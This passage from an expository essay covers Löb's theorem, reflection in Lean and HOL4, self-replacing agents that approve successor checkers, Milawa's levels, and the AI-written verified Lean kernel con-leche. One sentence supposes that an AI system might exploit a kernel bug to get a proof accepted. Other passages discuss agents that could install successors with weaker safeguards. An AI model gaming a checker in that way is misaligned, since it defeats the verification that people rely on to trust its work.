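Bresolin and Mamino's proof uses models in both directions. It turns a proof in set theory into a proof in Lean about Werner's trees. To reach a statement about Lean's own numbers, they had to show that the numbers built from trees match Lean's `Nat`, and they checked this part in Lean. The match fails for some models. For example, Lean can also build a model of ZFC in which "ZFC is inconsistent" is true, so that model has extra "numbers" that `Nat` lacks. Similarly, showing that a child's theorem is true in some model helps a parent only if the statement means the same inside the model and outside it.

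### An agent that starts with five universes

Suppose an agent reasons in Lean's theory with five universes above `Prop`, and each later generation has one fewer universe than its parent. Step B of the parent's argument now concerns the child's theory, which has four universes, so Löb's theorem does not prevent the parent from proving it. The sequence resembles Fallenstein and Soares's tower of theories, but uses universes instead of added reflection axioms.

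| Generation | Universes | Set theory it can interpret, with choice | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | ZFC with 3 inaccessible cardinals | 4 universes |
| 2 | 4 | ZFC with 2 inaccessible cardinals | 3 universes |
| 3 | 3 | ZFC with 1 inaccessible cardinal | 2 universes |
| 4 | 2 | ZFC | 1 universe |
| 5 | 1 | Too few universes for Werner's encoding | No universes |
| 6 | 0 | Too few universes for Werner's encoding | None |

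The first agent knows that the four-universe theory contains no contradiction, but its successor, which uses that theory, cannot prove this. The sixth agent can still act on its own proofs, but the series has no weaker theory left for it to give a successor.

The table assumes that each generation has one universe fewer than the last, the smallest possible drop. Translating through set theory can require a larger drop. Four universes give ZFC with two inaccessible cardinals, which by Carneiro's count is enough to prove Lean with two universes consistent. If each generation lost two universes, the agents would have five, three and one, and the third agent would be the last.

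Even the second agent could have trouble in practice. In *Theory of Lean with n universes*, a discussion on Lean's community forum, Rute (2024) estimated that proofs in Mathlib use at most about four universe levels, while Kevin Buzzard said five. By either count, an agent with three universes could not check all of Mathlib as it stands. Carneiro replied that this way of counting is naive, since it gave five for a trivial statement about the empty set, and that finding a better one is an open research question.

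A designer could start with a theory that has more universes. In the same discussion, Carneiro estimated that Lean's kernel can represent about two million (2²¹). An agent that replaced itself once a second would use these up in 24 days, but one that did so once a year would take about two million years. The limit on generations is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears. But no agent in the chain can build an exact copy of itself, and the designers still have to believe that the first theory is sound, which no agent in the chain can prove.

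### Why the whole theory remains out of reach

Every Lean proof is finite, so it mentions only finitely many universes. Let Leanₙ be the part of Lean limited to n universes. Every theorem of Lean is then a theorem of some Leanₙ. Lean has no highest universe, so for each n, it can use higher universes to prove Leanₙ consistent. It might therefore seem that an agent using all of Lean would never run out of universes for such proofs.

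Lean still cannot combine these results into one proof that Leanₙ is consistent for every n. Such a proof would use some finite number of universes, say m. Leanₘ would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. By contrast, one argument in ordinary HOL covered all the statements "there are at least n individuals". Here, the argument for a larger n needs more universes, so no single proof can cover every n.

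The same distinction applies to Bresolin and Mamino's theorem. They describe the set theory as ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, but their proof treats this as a separate axiom for each n, stating that at least n exist. A single axiom stating that infinitely many exist would be stronger, because it would provide a model of all of Lean at once and so prove Lean consistent, which Lean itself cannot do.

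A parent that uses all of Lean can therefore accept its child's finished proofs one at a time. For each proof, the parent can count the universes it uses and apply reflection for that fragment of Lean. In Rute's discussion, François Dorais worried that while checking a proof, the kernel might use higher universes than those in the proof itself. Carneiro suggested a kernel that stops with an error whenever it meets a universe above a chosen limit. If such a kernel accepts a proof, the proof and all the computation used to check it belong to the fragment.

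This does not help with proofs the child has not found yet. To approve the child in advance, the parent has to set a limit on universes before building it. If the child later needs a proof that uses one more universe than the limit allows, it cannot act on that proof, even though the parent could have.

### A working reflection principle for HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar turned this kind of result into a tool, with self-replacing systems in mind. Their software works in HOL4, another proof assistant for higher-order logic. They distinguish outer HOL, the logic HOL4's users work in, from inner HOL, a copy of that logic represented as data inside it. For a given statement φ, the software proves in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true.

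The first half of the argument is a soundness theorem from Kumar's earlier work, which shows that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. The second half connects truth in a model with truth outside it. Let Safe(t, v) be a statement about two numbers, such as "v is not t + 1", and let φ be "for all t, Safe(t, 0)". In inner HOL, φ is a tree of symbols that includes the name "Safe", and a model could give that name any meaning that fits the axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar's software constructs a model in which every name means what it means outside. It proves that each part of the inner formula stands for its outer counterpart, working up from the smallest parts to the whole formula. It also replays the definition of every constant and type the formula uses.

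The model requires a type μ with room for a universe of sets. Kumar's earlier work assumed the axioms of set theory for such a type. Fallenstein and Kumar derived those axioms from what MIRI called a simpler axiom, that μ is the size of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This means that μ has three properties:

- It is uncountable.
- It is larger than the set of all subsets of any smaller set.
- It is not the union of a smaller number of smaller sets.

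Harrison's axiom I requires only the first two. Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that their assumption is stronger than a model of HOL needs. They chose it because set theorists have studied it for a long time, which gives some assurance that the formal axioms are right. The resulting theorem is:

(μ is strongly inaccessible and larger than ind) → (□ᵢₙₙₑᵣ φ → φ)

The software can prove this for any φ that does not mention μ, even a false one. For example, "for all t, Safe(t, 1)" is false because 1 is 0 + 1, so the theorem implies that inner HOL cannot prove it. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the box refers to inner HOL, which lacks the assumption about μ.

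A second version, called uniform reflection, covers all values of v in one theorem: for every number v, if inner HOL proves Safe(t, v) for all t, then Safe(t, v) is true for all t. The parent needs this form because it does not know in advance which v its child will choose.

### Model polymorphism

When updates can change the replacement mechanism, each new version needs reflection for its own successors, but its proofs are in inner HOL, where the assumption about μ is not available. Adding an inaccessible cardinal to inner HOL does not solve this, because outer HOL then needs two. In general, outer HOL needs n + 1 inaccessible cardinals to justify proofs that assume n, just as a type theory needs an extra universe.

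Fallenstein and Kumar's solution is to make the number of cardinals a variable. Let LCA(t) be the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before and all large enough to contain ind. Let Safe(t, v) now mean that system v, and every later version it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Each system installs an update v only if it receives a proof in inner HOL of this statement:

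for all t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)

The software proves a matching reflection principle in outer HOL. If such a proof exists, then

for all t, LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)

Suppose an engineer wants to show that the original system, v₀, is safe for three updates. The engineer verifies v₀'s own behavior directly and assumes LCA(3). Any update v₁ that v₀ accepts must come with the required proof, so reflection gives Safe(2, v₁). Since v₁ is safe for the two remaining updates, v₀ is safe for all three. The proof for v₁ can use the same reasoning one level down, where LCA(2) gives Safe(1, v₂) for the next system. At the last update, LCA(1) gives Safe(0, v₃).

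Each update uses up one cardinal but leaves one fewer update to account for, so these changes cancel. Because t is a variable, every version can require the same statement of its successor, word for word. An agent that counts down from five universes would have to lower a number in the requirement at each update. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's κ construction relies on the same cancellation.

To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, the engineer has to assume LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this holds in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal κ, which is inaccessible and has κ inaccessible cardinals below it. Set theorists commonly study Mahlo cardinals, but assuming that one exists is much stronger than assuming that one inaccessible cardinal exists.

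The software has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. It proves the reflection theorems automatically, including the version with LCA for any Safe that contains no type variables. Fallenstein and Kumar left building the operating system, or any other program that replaces itself, for future work. Whoever builds one would also have to define Safe for a real program and prove that the checker it runs accepts only what inner HOL proves.

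## Provers that replace their own checker

Milawa, a theorem prover that predates Fallenstein and Kumar's work, is the closest existing system to an agent that installs its successor. As Davis (2009) describes in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, it starts with a simple proof checker and switches to a more powerful one once it has a proof that the new checker accepts only formulas the first could also prove. It does this ten times before anyone uses it for ordinary work.

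### A checker that users can replace

Milawa is modeled on ACL2, a prover that engineers have used to verify processors and other hardware. ACL2 reports that a formula is a theorem without producing a proof object, so its users have to trust a large and complicated program. Davis wanted a prover that worked like ACL2 but gave people better reason to trust it. Having the prover verify itself would not be convincing, because it would be "like asking someone 'Do you ever lie?'"

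Milawa therefore starts from a kernel short enough for people to read and judge, at about 1,700 lines of Lisp code. The first 800 lines define the Level 1 checker, which accepts only the primitive steps of Milawa's logic. The rest process commands, such as those to prove a theorem, define a function or switch to a new checker.

The switch is possible because ordinary functions in Milawa's logic are also Lisp programs. A user can define a new checker, prove theorems about it as a mathematical function, and then run it. The Level 1 checker is also a function in the logic, so theorems can compare the two checkers.

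Before the kernel switches to a new checker N, the current checker must have accepted a proof of N's fidelity, which is the claim that

N accepts a proof of φ → □φ

for every φ. Here □φ means that some proof of φ exists that Level 1 would accept. The claim covers every possible list of axioms, so N does not need new approval when a user defines another function and the kernel adds the definition as an axiom.

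### The switch to Level 2

One of the rules that Level 2 adds goes from A ∨ B ("A or B") to B ∨ A. Level 1 has no such rule, but it accepts ¬A ∨ A for any A, and it has a rule called cut, which goes from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C to B ∨ C. With A in place of C, these give the same result:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ∨ B | given |
| 2 | ¬A ∨ A | basic rule of Level 1 |
| 3 | B ∨ A | cut, from lines 1 and 2 |

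The switch to a checker with the new rule then goes as follows:

1. The user defines a builder, a function that takes any proof of A ∨ B and adds lines 2 and 3 to it.
2. The user proves that if Level 1 accepts the original proof, it also accepts the builder's output, and that this output ends in B ∨ A.
3. The user defines Level 2's test for the new rule. The test only confirms that the two halves of the formula have changed places, and it never runs the builder.
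4. It follows from step 2 that if a proof step passes the test and its starting formula is provable, then its conclusion is provable.
5. The user proves the same for the other new rules, 26 in all. An induction over the steps of a proof then gives the fidelity of Level 2.
6. Level 1 checks the complete proof of fidelity, and the kernel starts running Level 2 instead.

Level 2 can therefore accept a proof without anyone writing out the Level 1 version. Davis's supervisor, Moore, stresses in his talk abstract *Milawa* that this longer proof "does not have to be generated", because Davis proved that it exists.

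The new rule for swapping the halves of a formula saves few steps, but another new rule replaces 126 primitive steps. Early in the project, Davis seriously doubted that a Level 1 proof of Level 2's fidelity would be practical. The proof, including its supporting lemmas, came to 4,188 theorems and 1.7 gigabytes.

### Eleven levels

Davis could not switch directly from Level 1 to the final prover because the proof would have been far too large for the available computers, so he introduced intermediate checkers. Level 2 checks the proof of Level 3's fidelity, Level 3 checks Level 4's, and so on up to Level 11. Each fidelity claim still refers to provability at Level 1. The later levels add whole algorithms, such as splitting a problem into cases or simplifying it with earlier theorems, and Level 11 can apply a series of tactics as a single step.

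To measure the savings, Davis built a proof of the same lemma at each level. The lemma concerns the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions. Proof sizes are in conses, the pairs Lisp uses to build its data.

| Level | Proof size (million conses) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran out of memory after 25 gigabytes | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 4 | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
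| 9 | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | 3 minutes |

From Level 2 to Level 11, the lemma's proof became about 300 times smaller and 190 times faster to check. The gains vary between proofs, and a new level does not always help. This proof took slightly longer to check at Level 5 than at Level 4.

Davis first worked out the fidelity proofs in ACL2, only as a plan, and then redid them with the final prover. Milawa's kernel had not yet verified that prover, so software translated each proof into steps that the level below could check. The new prover thus helped produce the proofs that justified installing it, which was safe because an already trusted checker examined the result. Davis ran the complete sequence of 13,563 theorems on several computers and versions of Lisp, and successful runs took between 19 hours and 13 days. Some runs crashed or ran out of memory, but none rejected a proof.

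### Where Löb's theorem applies

Fidelity is a form of checker correctness, which Löb's theorem does not prevent a theory from proving. It means that if N accepts a proof of φ, then □φ holds, and its proof does not use □φ → φ. Once N accepts a proof of φ, the kernel adds φ to its list of theorems, although fidelity establishes only □φ. As with Weaver's changed license, this step is part of the machine's design and not a theorem of its logic.

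The drawback is that no new checker can prove anything that Level 1 could not prove in principle. For example, Milawa's logic can express the claim that Level 1 never accepts a proof of False. By Gödel's theorem, Level 1 cannot prove this if the logic is consistent, so Level 11 cannot either. The practical gain is still large, since the lemma in the table had no Level 1 proof that would fit in the computer's memory. Adding a level also doesn't weaken the logic, so Milawa could keep adding levels indefinitely, unlike an agent that loses a universe with each generation.

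Löb's theorem does apply to a more general claim, that the switching rule is safe for every checker that might ever pass it. Let All be a checker that accepts every formula. Its fidelity would mean that every formula has a Level 1 proof, which is equivalent to □False. If the switching rule is safe, then All is faithful whenever its fidelity is provable:

□□False → □False

Milawa can verify a particular successor if it finds a proof that the successor is faithful, but it can't prove in advance that every successor it might approve will be faithful. By Löb's theorem, it could prove this only if it also proved □False, the statement that its own logic is inconsistent.

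A consistent theory can even approve All. An example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This theory proves □False, so it proves that every formula is provable and therefore that All is faithful. A kernel for this theory would install All and then accept a proof of False. The switching rule is safe only if what the theory proves about fidelity is true, and consistency does not guarantee that.

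### A soundness proof down to the machine code

The general guarantee has to come from a stronger theory. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, supplied it in higher-order logic, using the HOL4 proof assistant. Their proof has three parts:

- Milawa's logic is sound. Higher-order logic is strong enough to define what it means for a Milawa formula to be true, and to prove that the logic's 13 inference rules derive only true formulas.
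- The kernel follows the logic. Every formula it accepts has a proof in the logic, and every checker it installs is faithful, whatever switches a user makes.
- The computer runs the kernel correctly. Ordinary Lisp systems are too large to verify easily, so the two researchers built a small one called Jitawa and verified its 8,200 machine instructions.

The first part finally proves that "provable implies true" for Milawa's logic. Löb's theorem permits this because the proof is in HOL, which is stronger than Milawa's logic. Together, the three parts show that Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or reports only true formulas. A program that always stopped with an error would also satisfy this theorem, so Davis and Myreen ran Milawa through all eleven levels on Jitawa. The run took five days and produced no errors.

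The verification found no bug that would let Milawa prove something false. It found two minor mistakes, one of which let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists. Both were in the main text of Davis's dissertation, where many careful readers had missed them.

Users still have to trust HOL4, the operating system, a mathematical model of the processor and a short C program that allocates memory. They also have to trust that the definitions in the theorem mean what they should. Building and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years, and Davis and Myreen expected a mainstream prover to be considerably harder.

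### Proof by reflection in Rocq and Lean

Rocq and Lean do not let users replace the kernel, but users can shorten individual proofs in a similar way. In proof by reflection, a user proves that a decision procedure is correct for a limited class of statements, then runs the procedure instead of writing out long proofs.

Suppose `Even` has two rules: 0 is even, and if n is even, then n + 2 is even. A direct proof that 100 is even uses the second rule 50 times. A Lean user could instead define a function that tests whether a number is even:

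```
def check : Nat → Bool
  | 0     => true
  | 1     => false
  | n + 2 => check n
```

The user then proves the following theorem once:

```
check_sound : ∀ n, check n = true → Even n
```

The proof is by induction. For 0, the first rule applies. For 1, `check` returns false, so there is nothing to prove. For n + 2, `check` gives the same answer as for n, so if the answer is true, n is even and the second rule applies. After that, one short line proves that 100 is even:

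```
theorem even_100 : Even 100 := check_sound 100 rfl
```

Here `rfl` has to prove that `check 100` equals `true`. The kernel confirms this by running `check` on 100. This still takes about 50 steps, but the proof object does not have to record them because they are computation. Lean's `decide` tactic automates this kind of proof for statements that have a decision procedure.

More useful procedures work on encoded formulas. Davis describes one by Grégoire and Mahboubi that proves equations between polynomials in Rocq. To prove (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1, it represents both sides as data and computes a standard form for each. A theorem guarantees that an expression always equals its standard form, so if the two standard forms match, the equation holds. In Isabelle, Chaieb and Nipkow verified a procedure for statements about adding and comparing whole numbers. It was reportedly 200 times faster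 than an equivalent that constructed every proof step, but it needed an experimental new rule that let the system treat a program's output as a proof.

Lean can run such a procedure as compiled code instead, which saves more time but requires trust in the compiler. Milawa also runs its new checkers as compiled code, which is one reason to verify Jitawa.

`check_sound` concludes that n *is* even, whereas a fidelity theorem concludes only that a proof of this exists. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because `check` handles only one kind of statement, and Lean can define when statements of that kind are true. A version for every statement in Lean would need a definition of truth for all of Lean, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Milawa's switching rule can cover every formula in its logic only because it uses provability instead of truth. Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection tool for HOL supports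 conclusions about truth for a much wider class of statements than `check` handles, but it requires a stronger outer theory.

### An upgrade rule for an agent

Suppose an agent acts only on proofs in T, has a goal G that requires a certain file to survive, and wants to install a faster checker, N. If the agent may take an action b only when it has a full proof of b → G, N is of little use, because the agent still couldn't take an action whose full proof would not fit in memory, even if N accepted a short argument for it. Installing N is also an action, so the agent would first have to prove that installing N leads to G. That proof requires step B of the parent's argument, which Löb's theorem blocks.

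An agent modeled on Milawa would need separate rules for ordinary actions and for upgrades:

1. Take an action b if the current checker accepts an argument for b → G.
2. Install N if the current checker accepts a proof that N accepts only what the original checker could prove.

The agent needs only step A to follow the upgrade rule. It can prove that every action it takes with N will have a proof in T, which is the standard its actions met before. The agent can't conclude from this that the file will survive, though its designers can if they believe that T is sound. An agent could therefore adopt Milawa's rule, but its designers would have to justify it.

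The upgrade rule also needs a safeguard against useless checkers. Davis and Myreen point out that Milawa could safely install a checker that rejects every proof. An agent that did this would never take another ordinary action, and it could not approve a better checker unless it had already proved that checker's fidelity. Milawa avoids the problem because Davis made each level accept the proof steps of earlier levels. An agent's rule could also require a proof that the new checker accepts the old one's proof steps. Löb's theorem does not prevent such a proof, because the claim is only about which proofs two programs accept.

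A harder problem is that these rules cover only changes to the checker. Milawa's command processor, which enforces the switching rule, never changes. An agent that could rewrite all of its code might install a successor with a weaker upgrade rule. Even if every successor kept the same rule word for word, Löb's theorem would prevent the agent from proving in general that all later versions would meet its standard. It could prove this only for a sequence of upgrades that it can already show to be faithful.

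These upgrades would make an agent faster without strengthening its theory. An agent that uses Peano arithmetic could replace its checker any number of times and still be unable to prove that the player wins the hydra game from every starting height. It might also need a new axiom to reason about the file's safety if it learned that a disk had become unreliable, but the upgrade rule provides no way to decide whether to accept one.

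## A Lean kernel written by AI and proved consistent in Lean

In July 2026, Joachim Breitner went on leave from the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, but kept working on Lean. AI models had started finding bugs in Lean's checkers, and the verification of Lean4Lean was unfinished. Breitner wondered if there was a quicker way to get a checker that could be trusted to accept only valid proofs. By mid-October, Lean's developers were distributing one, called con-leche, with Lean. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and the proof that it is consistent.

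### Justifying one proof at a time

Breitner's first plan was to leave the checker unverified and make it justify every step it took. On July 30, Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda, an existing Lean checker in Rust, by adding a small proof system for set theory. As in HOL, only a few trusted functions in that system could create theorems. Each Lean expression e stands for a set, written [e], and the checker had to back up its work with theorems about these sets:

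- When it computed e to e′, or decided that the two were equal, it proved [e] = [e′].
- When it worked out that e had type t, it proved [e] ∈ [t].

The rest of the checker could then have bugs without putting any accepted proof in doubt, as long as the small system was sound.

The modified checker eventually handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use. One reason was that it had to keep track of statements about sets, which could become very large. The other was that less can be inferred from facts about sets than from facts about types. Suppose the checker has to replace `(fun x => x + 1) 2` with `2 + 1`. In Lean's type theory, a function applied to an argument is well typed only if the function accepts arguments of that type, so if the whole expression is well typed, 2 must be a permitted argument. This doesn't follow from the fact that [(fun x => x + 1) 2]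 belongs to [Nat], because set theory can assign a value even to a nonsensical application, and that value might happen to be a number. The checker therefore had to work out the types of the parts again before each such step, which Breitner calls the "certification tax".

### Inductive types from five basic ones

Breitner abandoned this checker but kept a by-product that dealt with inductive types, the largest gap in Lean4Lean's theory. The most complicated inductive types are nested ones, such as trees in which each node holds a list of trees. Lean's kernel translates this tree type into two types that refer to each other, one for trees and one for lists of trees. It then copies the recursor and its computation rules back to the original type. The checker needed a proof that the copied rules were true, so Breitner extended the translation to prove each one as an ordinary Lean theorem.

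This became a separate tool, which Breitner announced on August 17. It can construct every kind of inductive type that Lean allows from five basic ones:

- equality;
- quotients, which treat some members of a type as equal;
- a type with one member;
- pairs in which the type of the second item can depend on the first;
- the natural numbers.

The tool also proves the computation rules for each type it constructs. Someone modeling Lean in set theory can therefore supply sets for the five basic types and use the tool's constructions for the rest. Breitner considers the abandoned checker a crucial step toward con-leche because of this tool.

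### The theorem and its assumption

With con-leche, Breitner returned to the idea of verifying a checker once instead of justifying every run. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is a collection of declarations, such as all of Mathlib's definitions and theorems with their proofs. The model follows Carneiro's, in which the set for `False` is empty, so no accepted environment contains a proof of `False`.

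In the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Carneiro divided the problem into two theorems. The first is that everything the kernel accepts is derivable in Lean's theory, and the second is that this theory has a model. Carneiro worried more about the first, because trivial errors can easily occur in a big program. The con-leche theorem links the kernel's acceptance to a model in a single statement, so it covers the code as well as the logic. But it doesn't establish checker correctness, because it would still hold if con-leche accepted a statement that is true in the model but has no proof in Lean's theory.

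The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Carneiro's model needs more inaccessible cardinals as the number of universes grows, so the natural candidate is ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals for every n. Bresolin and Mamino describe this theory as consistent if and only if Lean is.

Gödel's theorem explains why con-leche needs an assumption of this strength. If con-leche handles any number of universes, then proving in Lean, without any assumption, that it never accepts `False` would in effect prove that Lean is consistent. A separate assumption for each n would not help, because a proof could use only finitely many of them, and Lean can already prove those with enough universes. The assumption therefore has to be a single statement that covers every n.

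Such a statement, A, could be an added axiom or a hypothesis of the theorem. The difference is small, because if Lean proves a theorem using axiom A, it can prove "if A, then the theorem" without the axiom. A hypothesis seems more likely. An environment with a false axiom has no model, so con-leche has to reject axioms it doesn't recognize. It accepts what appears to be its own development, so that development probably doesn't add an axiom.

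In either form, the guarantee resembles MetaRocq's, except that it assumes a claim about set theory instead of normalization. That claim is easier to assess because set theorists have studied inaccessible cardinals for decades, whereas nobody had studied normalization for the exact theory that MetaRocq specifies.

### Speed and coverage

The theorem does not guarantee that con-leche accepts any valid proofs, so only tests can show how useful it is. De Moura reports that on Mathlib it executes 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that compares Lean checkers, has since measured newer versions. The site's times assume a fixed number of instructions per second on one processor. The last column refers to a test named `con-leche`, which is apparently the checker's own development.

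| Checker | Language | Verification | Mathlib | `con-leche` test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | None | 33.7 min | 3.6 min |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | Partial | 40.3 min | 6.0 min |
| nanoda | Rust | None | 16.0 min | 1.4 min |
| con-leche | Lean | Consistency theorem | 17.0 min | 1.4 min |
| con-ron | Rust | Proved to follow con-leche's algorithm | 9.6 min | 0.9 min |

Verification has therefore not made con-leche slow, although the fastest unverified checker gets through Mathlib in about a minute.

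On the arena's 247 tests that have a right answer, con-leche gave no wrong answers, but it declined to judge six valid proofs and three invalid ones. The official kernel judged all 247 correctly. The arena also has corner cases where either answer is acceptable. In these, con-leche accepts several inputs that the official kernel rejects, and rejects at least one that the official kernel accepts.

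### What the old kernel's approval is worth

The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. That check is not conclusive, because the same kernel had recently accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

A bug in the old kernel matters here only if the consistency proof depends on that bug. Otherwise the proof is valid, and con-leche will reject other proofs that exploit the bug. Users who recheck their work with con-leche then depend on the old kernel only for the consistency proof.

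If the consistency proof depends on a bug, con-leche could be unsafe in ways that nobody has noticed. The proof could have come to depend on a bug by accident, or because an AI system under pressure to finish it found it easier to exploit the kernel than to prove the theorem.

Running con-leche on its own proof gives only weak protection by itself, because a checker that accepted everything would also accept a proof of its own consistency. But the official kernel has accepted the proof too, so an invalid step would have had to get past two programs. Both could still miss an error if an AI model misunderstood one of Lean's rules and built the same misunderstanding into the checker and its proof.

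Checkers by other programmers add more independent evidence, because an invalid consistency proof would have to pass them too. nanoda accepts the arena's `con-leche` test. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, so does kiota, a Rust kernel that its programmer wrote from scratch instead of adapting nanoda.

### From source code to a running program

The theorem concerns con-leche's source code, but users run a compiled program. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how someone could exploit this difference. An attacker alters a compiler to add a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. The altered compiler also recognizes its own source code and adds the same alteration to each new version of itself. The attacker can then restore the compiler's original source code, and anyone who reads it will find nothing wrong.

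A Lean compiler altered in this way could compile con-leche's source code into a program that accepts one particular false proof. The program could behave normally on everything else, including its own consistency proof, so the self-check would not reveal the problem.

Something similar can happen without an attacker. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) describes a toy checker whose compiled library came from an earlier version of its definition. The researchers used it to obtain a proof of `False` through a Lean command that accepts the result of compiled code without a kernel check. *count-catcher* (2026), which presents a verified checker that counts the solutions of logical formulas, lists what its users must still trust. The list includes Lean's compiler and runtime, a library for large numbers, and faster versions of library functions that nobody has proved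 equivalent to the originals. Users must also trust that the compiled checker matches its definition, because Lean does not test this when it loads the program.

To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust checker called con-ron. A tool named Aeneas converts the Rust code into Lean functions that distinguish a normal result from a crash and from a computation that never ends. Since these functions are ordinary Lean definitions, they can be compared with con-leche in a Lean proof. Con-ron's own proof does this and shows that con-ron refines con-leche's checking algorithm, which roughly means that con-ron accepts something only if the algorithm allows it. The consistency theorem therefore applies to con-ron too.

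A proof that both programs accept has passed checkers built with two different compilers and runtimes. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both have the same bug. An attacker using Thompson's method would have to alter both compilers so that the two checkers accept the same false proof.

con-ron does not protect against mistakes in the algorithm or in the statement of the consistency theorem, because it shares both with con-leche. Its guarantee also assumes that Aeneas interprets Rust correctly. Davis and Myreen's proof for Milawa goes further in this respect, since it covers the machine code and does not require trust in a compiler.

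### Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. Eight days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, had proposed four tests for AI-generated proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported a day after the release that Alpöge's proof passed all four:

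1. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct.
2. The library compiles.
3. The library proves that statement.
4. The exported proof is valid.

con-leche helped with the last two. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives details of checks run on the first day with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The exported proof took up 62 gigabytes. con-leche accepted its 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, and nanoda took nearly 28 minutes on 80. The official kernel, which uses a single thread, was still working on the export that evening, but had already accepted all 175,187 modules of the library one by one. Lean4Lean accepted them too, although five modules ran into its default step limit and passed only after Sutherland raised it.

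For the third test, con-leche's comparison mode read a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the Riemann hypothesis without proof, and confirmed that the library proves exactly this statement. For the first test, people still have to judge whether Mathlib's definition matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time declined the proof because they did not support a reflexive inductive type it contains. Such a type has a constructor that takes a function returning members of the same type. con-leche's latest source code supported the one in the proof, and by the next day the communities had also used con-ron to check it.

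Parts of the library can look strange to a human reader. One critic objected that the kernel had confirmed only the proof's structure, not whether its reasoning was right. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) replies that for a formal proof these are the same thing. A proof can establish that 2 = 2 and never use it without weakening the conclusion. If a sound kernel accepts the whole proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms used. Sutherland found that this proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

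The remaining doubt is whether Lean's logic is consistent. The communities argue that con-leche and con-ron answer this doubt, because both come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. This is helpful evidence, but the proof is written in Lean, and con-leche's consistency would be provable there even if Lean's logic were inconsistent. The consistency proof is persuasive because it follows an argument in ordinary set theory, which mathematicians can assess without relying on Lean.

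If con-leche accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, its guarantee would let someone who accepts the assumption about set theory conclude that the hypothesis is true, not merely true in some model. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain search through the whole numbers never finds a counterexample. If it were false, a finite calculation would show that, just as one would show that a program overwrites a file. The calculation would have the same result in every model, including the one that con-leche's theorem provides.

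### How far one checker approved another

con-leche resembles a new level of Milawa, since an existing kernel checked a proof about a new one before people relied on it. But Milawa's kernel switches to the new checker itself. At Lean, people decided to add con-leche, and the official kernel remains in use. Users can run a command that exports their work and checks it with the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and Lean4Lean. De Moura asks them to report any disagreement.

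Milawa accepts a new checker only with a proof that the old checker could have proved the same theorems. For con-leche, the official Lean kernel instead accepted a proof that the new checker's results have a model, conditional on an assumption about set theory. Someone has to supply that assumption from outside Lean.

The theorem also covers only particular versions of con-leche. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the logic of Lean's kernel, and Breitner makes the same changes to con-leche and repairs its proof each time. Each version is approved separately, like each of Milawa's levels, and there is no guarantee that covers every checker Lean's developers might adopt later.

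Claude did a large share of the work. About eleven weeks passed between Breitner's first request for the abandoned checker and de Moura's announcement of con-leche and con-ron. Davis and Myreen needed about four person-years for Milawa and Jitawa, though their proof also covered machine code. But de Moura says Breitner supervised Claude heavily. Breitner decided to interpret Lean's expressions as sets and gave up the first design when its drawbacks became clear. Carneiro had worked out the underlying model seven years earlier.

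Because a kernel checked the proof, users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning line by line, but they still have to trust the statement of the theorem, including its definition of a model. If that definition had allowed `False` to stand for a set with a member, the official kernel could have accepted a proof that every accepted environment has a model, and con-leche might still accept a contradiction. Finding such a mistake takes someone who understands what the theorem was supposed to guarantee.

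## Where checkers have failed in use

The bugs that prompted Breitner to start con-leche were in Lean, but Rocq has a longer public record. Rocq's developers maintain a list, *critical-bugs.md*, that covers stable releases from version 8.0 (2004). The edition for version 8.20 (2024) describes 49 fixed bugs and 6 unfixed ones. Sozeau and colleagues report an average of one critical bug a year, which would give about 20 over that period, so their figure depends on what counts as critical.

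### Twenty years of bugs in Rocq

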